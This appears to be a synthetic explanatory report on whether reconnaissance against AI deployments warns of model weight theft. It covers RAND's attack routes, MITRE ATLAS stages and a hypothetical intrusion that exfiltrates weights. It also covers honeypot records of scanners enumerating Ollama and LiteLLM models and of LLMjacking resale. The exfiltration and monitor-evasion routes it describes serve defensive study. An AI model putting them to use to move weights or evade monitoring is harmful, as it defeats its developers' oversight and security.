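# Reconnaissance against AI deployments as an early warning of model weight theft

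## What weight theft is and what could give warning of it

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. A language model turns text into numbers, then multiplies and adds them through many layers to predict the text that comes next. The weights are the multipliers, and training, which is long and expensive, sets them. After training, they are stored in computer files, and anyone who copies the files has the model. Weight theft is copying those files, or enough of their content to run the model, without permission.

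Models are attractive to steal because they cost far more to train than to run. RAND (2024), an American research organisation that interviewed 32 security and AI experts, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It puts the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is roughly three quarters of a word). Besides the weights, a thief needs only computers and the model's architecture (the arrangement of its layers), which the thief may be able to work out from the weights. The thief can then run the model without the owner's restrictions or monitoring.

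The owner also cannot recall a stolen copy. RAND counts at least one leading model, and perhaps a second, that leaked permanently, citing news reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. A company can do very little after a theft, so its security staff would like to catch the acts that come before it, such as someone listing the models on a server, testing what a stolen credential can do, or sending unusual numbers of queries. It is far from clear that such acts show up reliably or early enough.

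### How large the files are, and where they sit

Frontier models, the most capable of their time, are very large files. The best public measurements of their size come from models whose makers publish the weights. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion weights, and Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, put the download at 1.56 terabytes. Its successor, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, has the same number of weights. File size also depends on how precisely each weight is stored. Kimi K3 uses between four and five bits per weight, and at 16 bits it would fill 5.6 terabytes.

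Companies that keep their weights secret mostly keep the sizes secret too. Alan D. Thompson, who compiles tables of model sizes, relays an outside estimate from April 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has about 9.7 trillion weights, with a range from 3.2 to 28.7 trillion. If it were stored as compactly as Kimi K3, the model would take up about 2 to 16 terabytes. The estimate is rough, but even 2 terabytes is far too much to send in an email, whereas a list of passwords would fit.

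The files can't stay locked in a vault, because a model is useful only while computers are running it. Before the model can do anything, someone has to decrypt the files and load them onto working machines, as OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* points out. The weights therefore turn up in several places:

- **The training cluster**, the group of linked machines that produces the weights and saves copies as training goes on.
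- **A storage bucket**, a large folder in a cloud provider's data centre, where finished and half-finished versions lie.
- **A model registry**, a catalogue of the company's models and versions, with a note of where the files for each one are.
- **Inference servers**, the machines that load the weights and answer users' requests.

According to OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024), several people had to approve any access to the research storage that held weights, and the network blocked outgoing traffic to any address not on an approved list. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* (May 2025) adds an egress limit, which caps how much data can leave a protected network in a given time and takes advantage of the large size of weight files.

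Inference is harder to isolate. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in the memory of graphics chips, notes that companies serve their models from rented chips and shared data centres in many locations, and that the same copy of the weights stays in place through millions of requests. These servers also have to exchange data with the outside world all day. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes hundreds of gigabytes flowing in and out of a provider's data centres daily, and a thief could hide stolen weights in this ordinary traffic.

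### Four aims that reports often mix

News stories and security reports use "model theft" for several different things. An attacker may want to:

1. copy the weights;
2. distil the model, which means training another model on its outputs;
3. run the model on someone else's account and at their expense, a crime that goes by the name of LLMjacking;
4. break into the company that runs the model, for its source code, its customer records or a ransom.

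An attacker can obtain a model's weights only by copying them. An outsider who does this over a network has to break in first, but most intruders want something else. Distillation copies a model's behaviour and doesn't give the distiller the original's files, however many queries they send. LLMjackers, who use a stolen account to query a model, get answers only until the account is closed.

Distillation is easily confused with weight theft, but it needs only the model's answers. In September 2026 three US security agencies warned that six China-based firms had used distillation on an industrial scale to extract capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The headline of eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) calls these campaigns attacks, perhaps rightly. RAND also lists distillation among the ways to steal weights, because it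 covers "mimicry" of weights as well as theft. Its list also includes model extraction, which tries to work out a model's weights from its answers and is a real borderline case. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) is stricter. It considers an attacker who has already taken over a server and wants the actual weights, and it explicitly excludes distillation.

The difference matters for warning because the four kinds of attacker leave different traces. A distiller never needs to enter the company's network and, if noticed at all, looks like a customer with unusual usage. An LLMjacker tests credentials and looks for models to use, which a weight thief might also do. Evidence about one group applies to another only to the extent that both do the same things.

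### From a leaked key to a weight file

Security analysts describe an intrusion as a series of stages, often called a "kill chain". The best-known catalogue for AI systems is *ATLAS*, which MITRE, an American non-profit, published in 2020 and still updates. felipepenha's *MITRE ATLAS* counts 16 stages in it, of which six are enough to follow a theft: reconnaissance, entry, discovery, movement, collection and removal. MITRE's *Reconnaissance* defines that stage as gathering information, actively or passively, that helps in choosing and attacking a target. Discovery is the same activity inside the network, and many writers call both reconnaissance.

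Suppose a company called Larkspur trains a frontier model and keeps everything in a rented cloud. A thief reads Larkspur's job adverts to learn which cloud it uses, then searches public code for the company's name. She finds a notebook that an engineer posted, containing an access key, a string of characters that lets a program act in the cloud account on the engineer's behalf. This is reconnaissance, and Larkspur's logs contain no trace of it because she has not yet touched the company's systems.

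She gains entry at two o'clock on Sunday morning by using the key. She first looks up whose key it is, then requests a list of users, a list of storage buckets, and permission to start a machine. The cloud grants some of these requests and refuses others. This is **permission probing**, and it appears in the cloud account's audit log, which records each request, who made it, the address it came from, and the result. The warning sign would be a run of refusals under a key normally used for one routine task.

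Fifteen minutes later, she tries to find out which models exist, a step called **model enumeration**. She requests the registry's list of entries and tries a few names that aren't on it. The audit log records this too, or an inference server's request log does if she queries a server. Probing and enumeration both belong to the discovery stage.

She learns from the registry where the newest weights are, but the engineer's key doesn't give her access to them. It does let her start jobs on a cluster that Larkspur uses for testing, and those jobs run under a different identity that can read weights. At half past three she moves to that cluster by starting a job there. The job collects the weight files onto a single machine. If Larkspur records individual file reads, the storage log will show many of them, but they come from an account that reads weights most nights anyway.

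At five she starts sending the files out. Larkspur has no egress limit and no list of permitted addresses. At one gigabit per second, a model the size of Kimi K3 takes about three and a half hours to send, so the transfer is finished by half past eight. The network log records one long outbound flow to an address nobody at Larkspur has seen before.

**Unusual inference volume** does not appear in this story because the thief did not need to prompt the model. It would show up in the inference service's usage records, which count requests and tokens for each account, and one would expect it from a distiller or an LLMjacker. It might matter in one kind of weight theft, in which a thief who controls an inference server hides pieces of the weights in the model's answers and collects them through accounts that keep asking questions. But by the time that traffic appears, the weights are already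 being removed.

An insider who is authorized to read the weights can begin at collection, without needing to probe or enumerate anything first.

### What counts as a warning

A precursor is an observable act that tends to come before theft or abuse. The word has a narrower official meaning that is worth knowing, because it comes with a discouraging claim. NIST's *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide*, which the US standards institute published in 2012, separates precursors, signs that an incident may happen in future, from indicators, signs that one may be happening now or may already have happened. It then says that most attacks have no precursors that the target could detect. (NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025) is the current edition of the guide.)

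That doesn't settle the matter, because NIST is talking about signs that come before the intrusion. By its definitions, the refused requests at Larkspur were indicators, because someone was already inside with a stolen key. But they were precursors to the loss of the weights, which came six and a half hours later. That interval, from the first visible precursor to the loss, is the lead time. Dwell time is the time between an intruder's entry and its discovery. If Larkspur's staff notice the strange address on Tuesday morning, the dwell time is a little over two days, and the lead time has passed unused.

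An alarm's false positive rate is the share of harmless events that set it off. The base rate is the share of all examined events that are what the alarm is meant to detect, and for weight theft it must be tiny. When nearly every event is harmless, even a small false positive rate means that most alarms are false. NIST says that an organisation may well receive thousands or even millions of alerts a day from its intrusion sensors.

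A useful warning must therefore point to theft more than to ordinary activity, and it must come while someone can still stop the theft.

An act is useful as a warning of theft if it occurs much more often before a theft than at other times. Measuring that difference requires records of activity before thefts and of ordinary activity. Even an act that precedes every theft is worthless as a warning if it also happens every working day, and all the candidates here can have innocent causes. Plenty of ordinary software requests a server's list of models when it starts up. New employees and badly written scripts constantly run into refusals. Query volume jumps when a customer launches a product.

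A sign may also distinguish criminals from employees without distinguishing weight thieves from LLMjackers. This hardly matters for the immediate response, since cancelling the key hinders both, but it matters a good deal if the next step is to take a whole fleet of inference servers offline.

INSA, an American association of intelligence professionals, published *A Framework for Cyber Indications and Warning* in 2018. It states that a warning is worth less the less time it leaves to react, and it calls a warning that arrives after the attack "news". The time available depends on how fast the weights are stolen, and Rinberg and colleagues distinguish three speeds. If ten thousand servers each leak a ten-thousandth of the weights at once, the theft is over before anyone can intervene. A leak that takes days or weeks gives a response team a chance to stop it. One that takes months or years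 may yield a model that is no longer worth having.

Defenders have at least one published target for response speed. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system for monitoring the company's own AI models. It aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes after the monitoring surfaces worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The system monitors AI models rather than intruders, and OpenAI says it is still improving how it collects and monitors security logs. Still, an hour would have been fast enough for Larkspur if someone had set an alert for the refusals at 2 a.m.

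That proviso is a major one, because the two tests conflict. At two o'clock, the evidence is a handful of refused requests that a tired engineer could have made. At five, a transfer of more than a terabyte to an unknown address has begun, which has almost no innocent explanation, but only three and a half hours remain before the transfer finishes. Limiting egress to a tenth of that speed would extend the remaining time to about a day and a half.

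## Threat analyses: which routes to the weights leave early signs

The thief at Larkspur got in with a leaked key. Many other routes lead to a model's weights, and some would have left no trace in the company's logs until the files were on their way out. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* is probably the fullest public list of these routes, and later work has adopted its vocabulary. It concentrates on how thieves could get in and what would stop them, with much less on the signs they would leave beforehand. Most claims about early signs are therefore inferences from its descriptions.

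### How RAND built its list

RAND's team collected attack vectors, or ways to reach the weights or get them out, from the literature and its interviews. It kept a vector if it found a real case of someone using it, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts reported real cases that had never become public. That left 38 vectors in nine categories, from unpatched software to military takeover. Experts then scored from 1 to 5 how likely each class of attacker would be to succeed with each vector in a single operation against an average tech company with basic security. Not every expert gave a number, so RAND calls the published scores a conceptual "center of mass" of these opinions.

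The list's scores measure feasibility, so a vector that scores 5 may or may not leave early signs. RAND also confined the list to steps that directly bring an attacker closer to the weights, which leaves out most reconnaissance, such as listing a company's models or testing what a key can do.

MITRE catalogues those steps in ATT&CK, which covers computer networks in general, and ATLAS, which covers AI systems. Both have a reconnaissance stage, before the attacker gets in, and a discovery stage, afterward. In ATT&CK, reconnaissance includes scanning a target's internet addresses, collecting employees' names and email addresses, and searching its websites and public code. Discovery includes finding out which accounts exist, what permissions they have, and which cloud services and storage buckets the company uses. ATLAS adds steps specific to AI, such as reading the company's research papers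 during reconnaissance to learn what it builds. During discovery, an attacker might look for model registries, training data and model files, or work out which family a model belongs to.

ATT&CK has long warned that reconnaissance is hard to detect. Much of it is so common that most alerts would be false alarms, and much of it happens where the target can't see it, so defenders may do better to watch for the entry that follows. Discovery is more promising because it happens on the company's own systems, which record it if logging is on. But neither catalogue measures how often a technique precedes a theft, or how often the person using it is an engineer doing their job.

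### Five classes of attacker and five security levels

RAND sorts attackers by the people, time and money behind an operation. Each class has a matching security level, from SL1 to SL5, which is the protection a system needs to thwart that class of attacker. Each level includes the protections of the levels below it and adds some monitoring.

| Attackers | Size of the operation | Level meant to stop them | Monitoring that the level adds |
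|---|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 | A log of which account opened the weights, and when |
| Opportunistic professionals | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 | A log of all sensitive actions that nobody can edit; control of stray copies |
| Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access and far fewer resources | SL3 | Automatic detection of unusual activity; decoys; an insider-threat programme |
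| Leading state services, standard operations | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | SL4 | An alert on anything outside a short list of known behaviours |
| The most capable states, top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | SL5 | Supervision of everyone with physical access |

SL3 is the first level that includes automatic detection of unusual activity. RAND's examples include jumps in data traffic, long connections, a sudden rise in the number of connections, and outputs too large for a human to read. RAND recommends adding these up across each user's sessions and across all users, so that an attack spread over many fake accounts can still be detected. SL3 also includes honeypots and decoys, such as a fake copy of the weights on a badly secured server that no employee can access, so that anyone who opens it sets off an alarm. RAND adds that many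 experts think such traps are ineffective.

At SL4, the system switches from looking for suspicious behaviour to treating every communication as suspicious unless it matches something the security team already understands. This would be unworkable on an ordinary company network. It is more plausible at SL4 because the level also limits what the machines can do, which RAND notes reduces the noise in monitoring.

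In 2024 RAND thought that nobody could yet achieve SL5. In the conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) described the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people that wanted to give American AI companies the option of SL5 within three years. The task force says in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that it has over 50 members, including AI company decision-makers, chip suppliers and data centre operators. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) set out a first version of a standard in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. Nevo, the first author of the 2024 RAND study, argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* for a national effort to achieve SL5.

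The work by Thiergart and colleagues matters here mainly because it assumes attackers are institutions whose expertise is years ahead of what is publicly known. Such attackers may well be able to evade the alarms too. RAND notes that an attacker with enough zero-days, which are software flaws the maker doesn't yet know about, can defeat monitoring software as well as the system it monitors. SL5 therefore relies heavily on isolation, keeping the weights on a network cut off from the outside world except when the model is serving users.

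### The nine routes

The next table lists RAND's nine categories in order. "Inference" marks entries where RAND doesn't discuss how a defender would notice the attack, and everything in the last column is inference.

| Route | Earliest sign a defender could see | Log or record | Must there be a sign? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | Probes for known software flaws (inference) | Firewall and server logs (inference) | No. A zero-day may work first time |
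| Compromising credentials | Lockouts and suspicious logins; then permission probing (inference) | Login records; cloud audit log (inference) | Usually, but it may look like normal work |
| Undermining access control | A session with no matching login (inference) | Login and certificate records (inference) | No. A good forgery looks valid |
| Bypassing the main security system | A stray copy of the weights; a stranger listing an open bucket (inference) | Searches for copies; storage log (inference) | No. Nobody may be logging that copy |
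| AI-specific attacks | Unusual numbers or patterns of queries | Inference service's request log | Yes for extraction, no for flaws in AI software |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | Unexpected contact between an isolated network and the internet | Isolation tests; network log | No. An eavesdropper may send nothing |
| Unauthorised physical access | An unknown visitor or device | Visitor log, cameras, device sweeps | No. It may happen in a hotel room |
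| Supply-chain attacks | Software that differs from a trusted copy | Integrity checks | No. The trusted copy may be the bad one |
| Human intelligence | A colleague's worry, or a report of an approach | Reports to the security team | No. The employee already has access |

Software attacks and stolen credentials look the most likely to give a defender early signs. Widely available toolkits let people with little skill try many known flaws against a server, and each attempt can leave a line in its log. But any company on the internet sees such attempts constantly, and they are almost no evidence that someone is after the weights. Attacks that use zero-days don't leave even that sign, and a well-funded criminal group could afford a zero-day at the market price RAND gives, between $10,000 and $2.5 million.

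Password guessing produces failed logins, which ordinary commercial tools report, but a password that an employee has typed into a fake login page works on the first try. RAND's cases include Lapsus$, a loose group with teenage members, which got into Microsoft, Nvidia and Okta using tricks of this kind. Defenders may still catch such intruders at the next step, because someone with a stolen credential often doesn't know what it gives access to and has to find out. This makes permission probing a better candidate for an early sign than most entries in the table.

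The next two routes can skip that step. In the SolarWinds attack, intruders forged the tokens that prove a user's identity to Microsoft's cloud. An attacker who forges a token with the right permissions doesn't need to test it. Bypassing the main security system may be even simpler, because training leaves behind half-finished versions of a model, and researchers make temporary copies and forget them. RAND worries about copies that the security team doesn't know about. In 2023 Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data through a link that granted too much access. That leak involved no theft of frontier weights, but the same amount of storage would hold about two dozen copies of Kimi K3.

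Model extraction is unusual among AI-specific attacks because it can't avoid leaving a trace. The attacker has to ask the model a very large number of questions, and the provider's request log can record each one, but someone still has to recognise them as an attack. The experts disagreed about whether extraction works on a whole frontier model, with views ranging from very easy to obviously infeasible. Distillation leaves similar traces. Flaws in AI software behave like other software flaws, and an attacker doesn't need to send a series of strange prompts to exploit one.

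RAND's "nontrivial access" category covers networks that are supposed to be isolated, as well as wiretaps and side channels (clues such as a machine's power use or radio emissions). One expert said that tests on classified networks found unintended contact with the internet about 300 times a year, so an alarm for such contact would also be set off by harmless events. An eavesdropper who only listens leaves no log entry. Many experts think a full set of weights is too big to leak through a side channel, but a decryption key is small, and a thief could use it to read an encrypted copy of the weights stolen by another route.

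Physical intruders leave traces, but these can look routine. At Sumitomo Mitsui Bank in London, attackers posing as overnight cleaners installed devices that recorded keystrokes, and a visitor log would presumably have listed them as cleaners.

In a supply chain attack, the reconnaissance happens at another company. In 2018 an attacker inserted malicious code into a popular software package, and nearly two months and 8 million downloads passed before anyone noticed. RAND suggests regularly comparing the software in use with a trusted reference copy, which catches tampering after installation but wouldn't catch a malicious update that the company had already accepted into the reference copy.

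The last route is through an employee who takes a bribe, gives in to a threat, or was trained by a foreign service before applying for the job. RAND cites a US Defense Department report in which people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest in almost 40 percent of convicted employees' cases. This is the closest RAND's discussion of warning signs comes to a measurement, but it may overstate how often there is a warning before a theft. People may have noticed the behaviour only after the theft, and the figure leaves out employees who were never caught, who may well have worried their colleagues less.

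### What RAND's later study adds

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the same framework to the techniques and know-how behind a model instead of its weights. Using a workshop and follow-up talks with 20 experts, it lists 44 attack vectors, six of them new. The new ones include coaxing secrets out of staff in conversation, obtaining them through former employees, and reading a screen over someone's shoulder.

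The experts worried most about human intelligence. They also rated several vectors as feasible even for amateurs, including exposed credentials, misconfigured systems and former employees. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute this to defenders' mistakes rather than attackers' skill. That finding applies fairly well to weights, since a careless setting can expose them too. The concern about human intelligence applies only partly. An engineer can reveal a training trick in conversation without leaving a computer record, but she can't pass on three trillion numbers that way. Whoever recruits her to steal weights still needs someone to move the files.

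The study warns that detecting planted employees remains difficult even at the second-highest security level. One of its suggestions, borrowed from outside computing, is to require employees to take holidays, because irregularities tend to surface when the person who usually handles a system is away.

### Watching the model registry

Neither RAND study says much about the log in which a weight thief's search might be easiest to see, the model registry's. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, do. They imagine someone with stolen or misused credentials who ignores the model's public interface and takes the weights straight from the registry, and they propose watching for:

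- downloads of weight files much larger than routine requests for information about a model;
- unusual promotions, such as someone moving an experimental version into production without authorisation, which may put it where it is easier to take;
- a burst of outgoing data soon after someone with special privileges has opened the files.

Most of these signs come late. At Larkspur, the large downloads and the outgoing burst were already the theft itself. Only an odd promotion might give hours or days of notice, and Larkspur's thief had no reason to make one. She requested the registry's list of models earlier, but this scheme counts such requests as part of the routine baseline. Catching model enumeration would require a different rule, such as an alert when an account that has never used the registry requests the whole list.

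Zhang and colleagues also suggest two alerts for tampering with a running model. One is raised when any account other than the company's authorised release system uploads or relabels a model, and the other when an unexpected program tries to attach itself to the memory of an inference server. The memory alert could also help detect theft, because a running server has the weights in memory. All of these are proposals in a position paper, which gives no false positive rates and reports no test against a real or simulated theft.

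### Who makes noise

Amateurs and opportunistic professionals are probably the noisiest attackers. They try many targets and often have to look around to learn what they have reached, which is the activity that logs capture best. They are also the least able to steal a frontier model from a well-defended company, so a security team could collect many warnings about the attackers who pose the least threat.

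RAND's third class of attackers includes both crime syndicates and insiders because defending against either takes a similar investment, but the two give very different amounts of warning. An outside gang has to search for the weights, which can expose it early, while a bribed researcher may open them every working day. The classes rank attackers by resources, and a single employee with no budget can leave fewer early signs than ten professional hackers with a million dollars.

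The top state services may leave no reconnaissance in the victim's logs, because they can learn the system's layout from a supplier, an intercepted message or a recruited employee. RAND says that most advanced, persistent intruders go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts it spoke to said that the vast majority of highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The published cases therefore overrepresent attackers who were noticed. Even if the reconnaissance goes unseen, the copying may still be noticed, since terabytes have to leave by some route, and an egress limit may slow even these attackers.

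These are expert judgements. Nobody in these studies counted thefts of weights or checked how often a given sign came before one. The judgements are least reliable for the routes least likely to leave a trace, which are physical access, supply chains and human intelligence. RAND's experts disagreed widely about these routes, though they largely agreed about ordinary hacking, and only two of the 32 people interviewed specialised in insider threats.

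## Honeypot records of strangers listing and testing AI models

There is better evidence than expert judgement for at least one early sign, model enumeration from outside before any break-in. Security companies and universities have put fake AI servers on the internet and recorded hundreds of thousands of requests from strangers, many of whom wanted to know which models the server had. (Listing models inside a company's cloud account with a stolen key leaves a different kind of record.) Enumeration from outside is extremely common, and where analysts could tell what the visitors wanted, it was usually free use of a model or someone's keys.

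### How an AI honeypot works

A honeypot is a fake system set up to record whoever connects to it. It has no legitimate users, so its operator doesn't have to separate strangers from customers. Many AI honeypots imitate Ollama, a free program for running language models on one's own computer. Ollama doesn't require a password. *Ollama in the Wild* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that a normal installation accepts requests only from the same machine, but that the standard packaged version and many tutorials open it to the network. Anyone who finds an open server can list its models, send them prompts, and add or delete models.

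*OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) describes an Ollama honeypot with no model behind it, which shows visitors a fixed list of well-known models and gives canned answers. Instant answers would look suspicious, so the team timed a real server and added delays of two to three seconds per answer, or nearly a minute if the visitor asks for a model that a real server would first have to load. A more elaborate version remembers each visitor for half an hour, does simple arithmetic and repeats words on request. The honeypot logs the visitor's IP address, the time, the command and the prompt.

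Hammouchi and Lenzini (2026), in *InferD*, argue against putting a real model behind a honeypot. A real model would be more convincing, but it would cost money to run, and strangers could misuse it. Their honeypot logs every command without executing any, and a firewall rule stops it from opening outside connections. It also offers planted keys as bait for thieves. However, a visitor who asks a question that requires reasoning will soon notice that there is no real model. Honeypots like this one probably lose their most careful visitors early, and those are the visitors a frontier developer would most like to know about.

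### The usual order of probes

Zenity Labs, the research group of a security company, describes three steps. The visitor first checks that the server is alive and which software version it runs, then finds out which models it has, and then tests what they can do. Here is an invented log of two visitors, A and B, following that order:

| Time | Visitor | Request | What the visitor learns |
|---|---|---|---|
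| 03:12:04 | A | The server's front page | It is alive and runs Ollama |
| 03:12:05 | A | `/api/version` | The version, and so which known flaws it may have |
| 03:12:06 | A | `/api/tags` | The names of three models |
| 03:12:08 | A | A prompt saying "hi" | The first model answers |
| 03:12:11 | A | A prompt asking which model this is | Whether the answer matches the listed name |
| 03:12:15 | A | A multiplication | The model can do a sum, so it may be real |
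| 09:40:31 | B | `/v1/models`, with the key "sk-test" | The server accepts a made-up key |

None of these requests breaks anything, since the software is built to answer them. In a real log, most visitors stop long before the last of these requests. Hammouchi and Lenzini ran their honeypot for eight weeks in 2026, and 71 percent of the 2,342 addresses that contacted it sent one request and never returned. The first probes arrived within hours, although nobody had advertised the server.

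Elzer and colleagues collected much more traffic. Their four honeypots, two in a commercial cloud and two on a university network, received 290,887 requests from 2,793 addresses in 84 days last summer. About 79 percent of the requests only read the version or information about the models. Of the prompts sent to the main text-generation command, three in five were arithmetic questions. The answers to such questions are easy to check, and they may also help senders spot honeypots.

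### Two scanners and a shop

GreyNoise, a company that monitors scanning across the internet, recorded 91,403 sessions on its Ollama honeypots between October 2025 and January 2026. Of these, 80,469 (88 percent) came from two IP addresses over eleven days starting on 28 December. The two sources tried more than 73 model endpoints, the addresses at which a server offers particular models, and sent requests in both OpenAI's and Google's formats. The models they looked for included GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and Grok, as well as models with public weights.

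Their prompts were harmless. The most common was "hi", which they sent 32,716 times. Others asked how many states the United States has or how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry". GreyNoise thinks the scanners chose dull questions to learn which model was answering without setting off alarms. It believes they were looking for misconfigured proxies, which are servers that pass questions to a commercial model using the owner's paid key. It judged that the scanners were professionals building a list of targets, mainly because both addresses had a long record of attempts to exploit known software flaws.

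GreyNoise judged that the other campaign it saw was probably run by security researchers or bug bounty hunters. The operators tried to trick the honeypots into contacting outside servers, which such people often do to confirm flaws, with 1,688 sessions in 48 hours over Christmas. An alarm that ranked the two campaigns by how aggressive they looked would have wrongly ranked this one higher, because the content of a request can be a poor guide to the sender's intentions.

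A second investigation suggests where some of the dull questions led. Cohen and Fogel (2026), in *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, analysed 35,000 sessions that the security company Pillar Security recorded in December 2025 and January 2026. They describe a business with three parts:

- **Scanning.** Bots look for open AI servers, or the operators look them up in Shodan and Censys, two public indexes of machines connected to the internet.
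- **Validation.** Other machines try placeholder keys, list the models and check the quality of the answers.
- **Resale.** A website called silver.inc sells access to more than 30 AI providers at 40 to 60 percent below the normal price.

Cohen and Fogel publish the internet address of the validating machine, which is also the address of one of GreyNoise's two scanners, the one responsible for 30,514 sessions. A shared address doesn't prove that one person ran everything, but the dates overlap and the behaviour matches. At least part of the enumeration campaign GreyNoise recorded was therefore probably supplying a shop that sells cheap access to models. This practice, called LLMjacking, doesn't require stealing the weights.

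Validation came two to eight hours after public scanning on average, which is the closest figure in these reports to a lead time. An owner who noticed the first scan might have had a few hours to close the server before the resellers tested it. The figure doesn't carry over to weight theft, because it measures the time until someone tests the server, not until someone copies a file from it. Splitting the work between a scanner and a validator also makes the sequence harder to follow. If the two use different addresses, an alarm that tracks each address separately will record two brief, apparently unrelated visits.

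### What the other honeypots caught

From 22 February to 3 June 2026, Zenity ran honeypots that imitated four AI programs. It counted about 60,000 liveness checks from 235 addresses, about 31,000 requests for the list of models from about 1,000 addresses, and 446 questions about a model's identity from 57 addresses. So more separate visitors listed the models than checked for liveness or asked about a model's identity.

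Two machines produced much of the traffic. One sent "Hi" to each of eight models exactly 2,619 times. If it ran for the whole period, it messaged each model about once an hour, which would fit a program checking that the server was still up. The other sent "hello" about 23,000 times across 31 models while trying 40 different keys. Zenity probably counted both as liveness checks, in which case they made up nearly three quarters of that category.

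Zenity admits that security researchers use the same techniques, but it takes the volume as a sign of a broad malicious campaign. The volume seems to be weak evidence, because a script on a timer can produce so much of it. Zenity also points out that threat-intelligence services had already flagged nine of the ten busiest addresses as suspicious or malicious. This is better evidence but not conclusive, because some of those flags may have been for scanning, and those would add little to the case for malice.

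Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*, which the cloud security company published in August 2026, gives no session counts but more detail about what intruders do after they find a server. Several of its examples involve LiteLLM, a proxy that can hold a company's keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and other providers at once. Because of a flaw, LiteLLM accepted any token, and visitors used the single letter "x" to request the list of models. Some intruders searched the running program's memory for its master key. In the same sessions they checked which models the proxy could reach, and on servers that still had the default key they asked the model for its name. Wiz interprets this question as a way to decide whether to steal the key, use up the owner's quota or leave. Wiz also caught attackers installing software to mine cryptocurrency. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* describes intruders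 who ran automated hacking agents on hijacked AI servers and aimed them at other people's systems.

The honeypot capture most relevant to weight theft is probably a program that Hammouchi and Lenzini found in 601 requests from three addresses. It was designed to run on a LiteLLM server and collect credentials. It would search the machine's memory and settings for about 80 named secrets, then obtain the machine's cloud identity and use it to open the company's stores of passwords and keys, including the kind of key that Larkspur's thief started with.

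The program would also send back what it collected inside the reply to the original request, so a company that watched only for new outgoing connections would miss it. But nothing suggests that the senders were after weights. Nobody used any of the planted keys during the eight weeks, which Hammouchi and Lenzini attribute partly to having left the keys on the honeypot instead of spreading them where thieves look for leaked ones.

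### Why the counts say little about theft

Honeypots record visits, but the purpose of a visit is seldom clear from the record. Every day for a year, Xu and colleagues scanned the public internet for Ollama servers and asked each one they found for its version and its list of models. They did this to measure exposure, but in a honeypot's log their visits would look just like the second and third lines of the invented example. Hammouchi and Lenzini likewise found that a substantial share of their visitors belonged to well-known scanning services.

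A honeypot also has no weights to steal, so its log can't show how often enumeration leads to theft. Measuring that would require records from real servers, including servers where strangers listed the models and did nothing more. The counts also don't show how many people are involved, because one person can use many addresses and a single address can send tens of thousands of requests. In Elzer and colleagues' study, 65 percent of addresses contacted only one of the four honeypots, which could mean many small operators or a few with many addresses each.

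The biggest problem with using these records as a warning of weight theft is that the honeypots imitate systems that usually hold no secret weights. An Ollama server typically runs a small model whose weights are already public. Visitors to Hammouchi and Lenzini's honeypot mostly asked for versions of Llama, Mistral, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen, which anyone can download for free. Hammouchi and Lenzini note that this is partly because a fake Ollama server attracts tools that expect small models. The scanners GreyNoise recorded did ask for closed models such as GPT-4o and Claude, but a proxy that offers those models holds only a key to the provider's service, and the weights stay in the provider's data centre.

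A stranger's request for the list of models at a frontier developer's public interface is therefore almost useless as a warning of weight theft, because theft is rare and harmless requests are common. The same request on an internal server that holds weights should be a much stronger warning, because scanners on the open internet can't reach that server and the few programs that need the list are known in advance. This is an inference from the differences between the two settings, and none of these honeypots tested it.

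### Servers that might hand over their models

Listing a server's models could matter directly for private weights if the server also lets visitors copy them out. Ollama's `push` command uploads a model to a registry elsewhere. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han et al., 2025) found 320,102 publicly reachable AI services in April 2025, nearly half of them running Ollama. In a sample of 384 Ollama servers, 75 percent responded to a request to list their models and 54 percent responded to the `push` command.

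An answer doesn't show that an upload would have succeeded. Also, only 2 percent of the sampled servers revealed their software version, which is odd because Xu and colleagues could read the version on at least 87 percent of live servers every day. The 54 percent figure is best taken as a sign that many servers leave the command open, not as a precise rate.

Counts of exposed Ollama servers differ by a factor of ten, mostly because some are totals over many months and others are snapshots:

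| Source | What it counted | Ollama servers |
|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | Entries in a search index, 20 April 2025 | 155,423 |
| SentinelLABS and Censys | All addresses seen over 293 days | 175,108 |
| Xu and colleagues | All addresses seen over a year | 152,137 |
| Xu and colleagues | Servers that answered on 13 February 2026 | 16,059 |
| Elzer and colleagues, from Shodan | Entries in a search index, 2026 | Nearly 20,000 |

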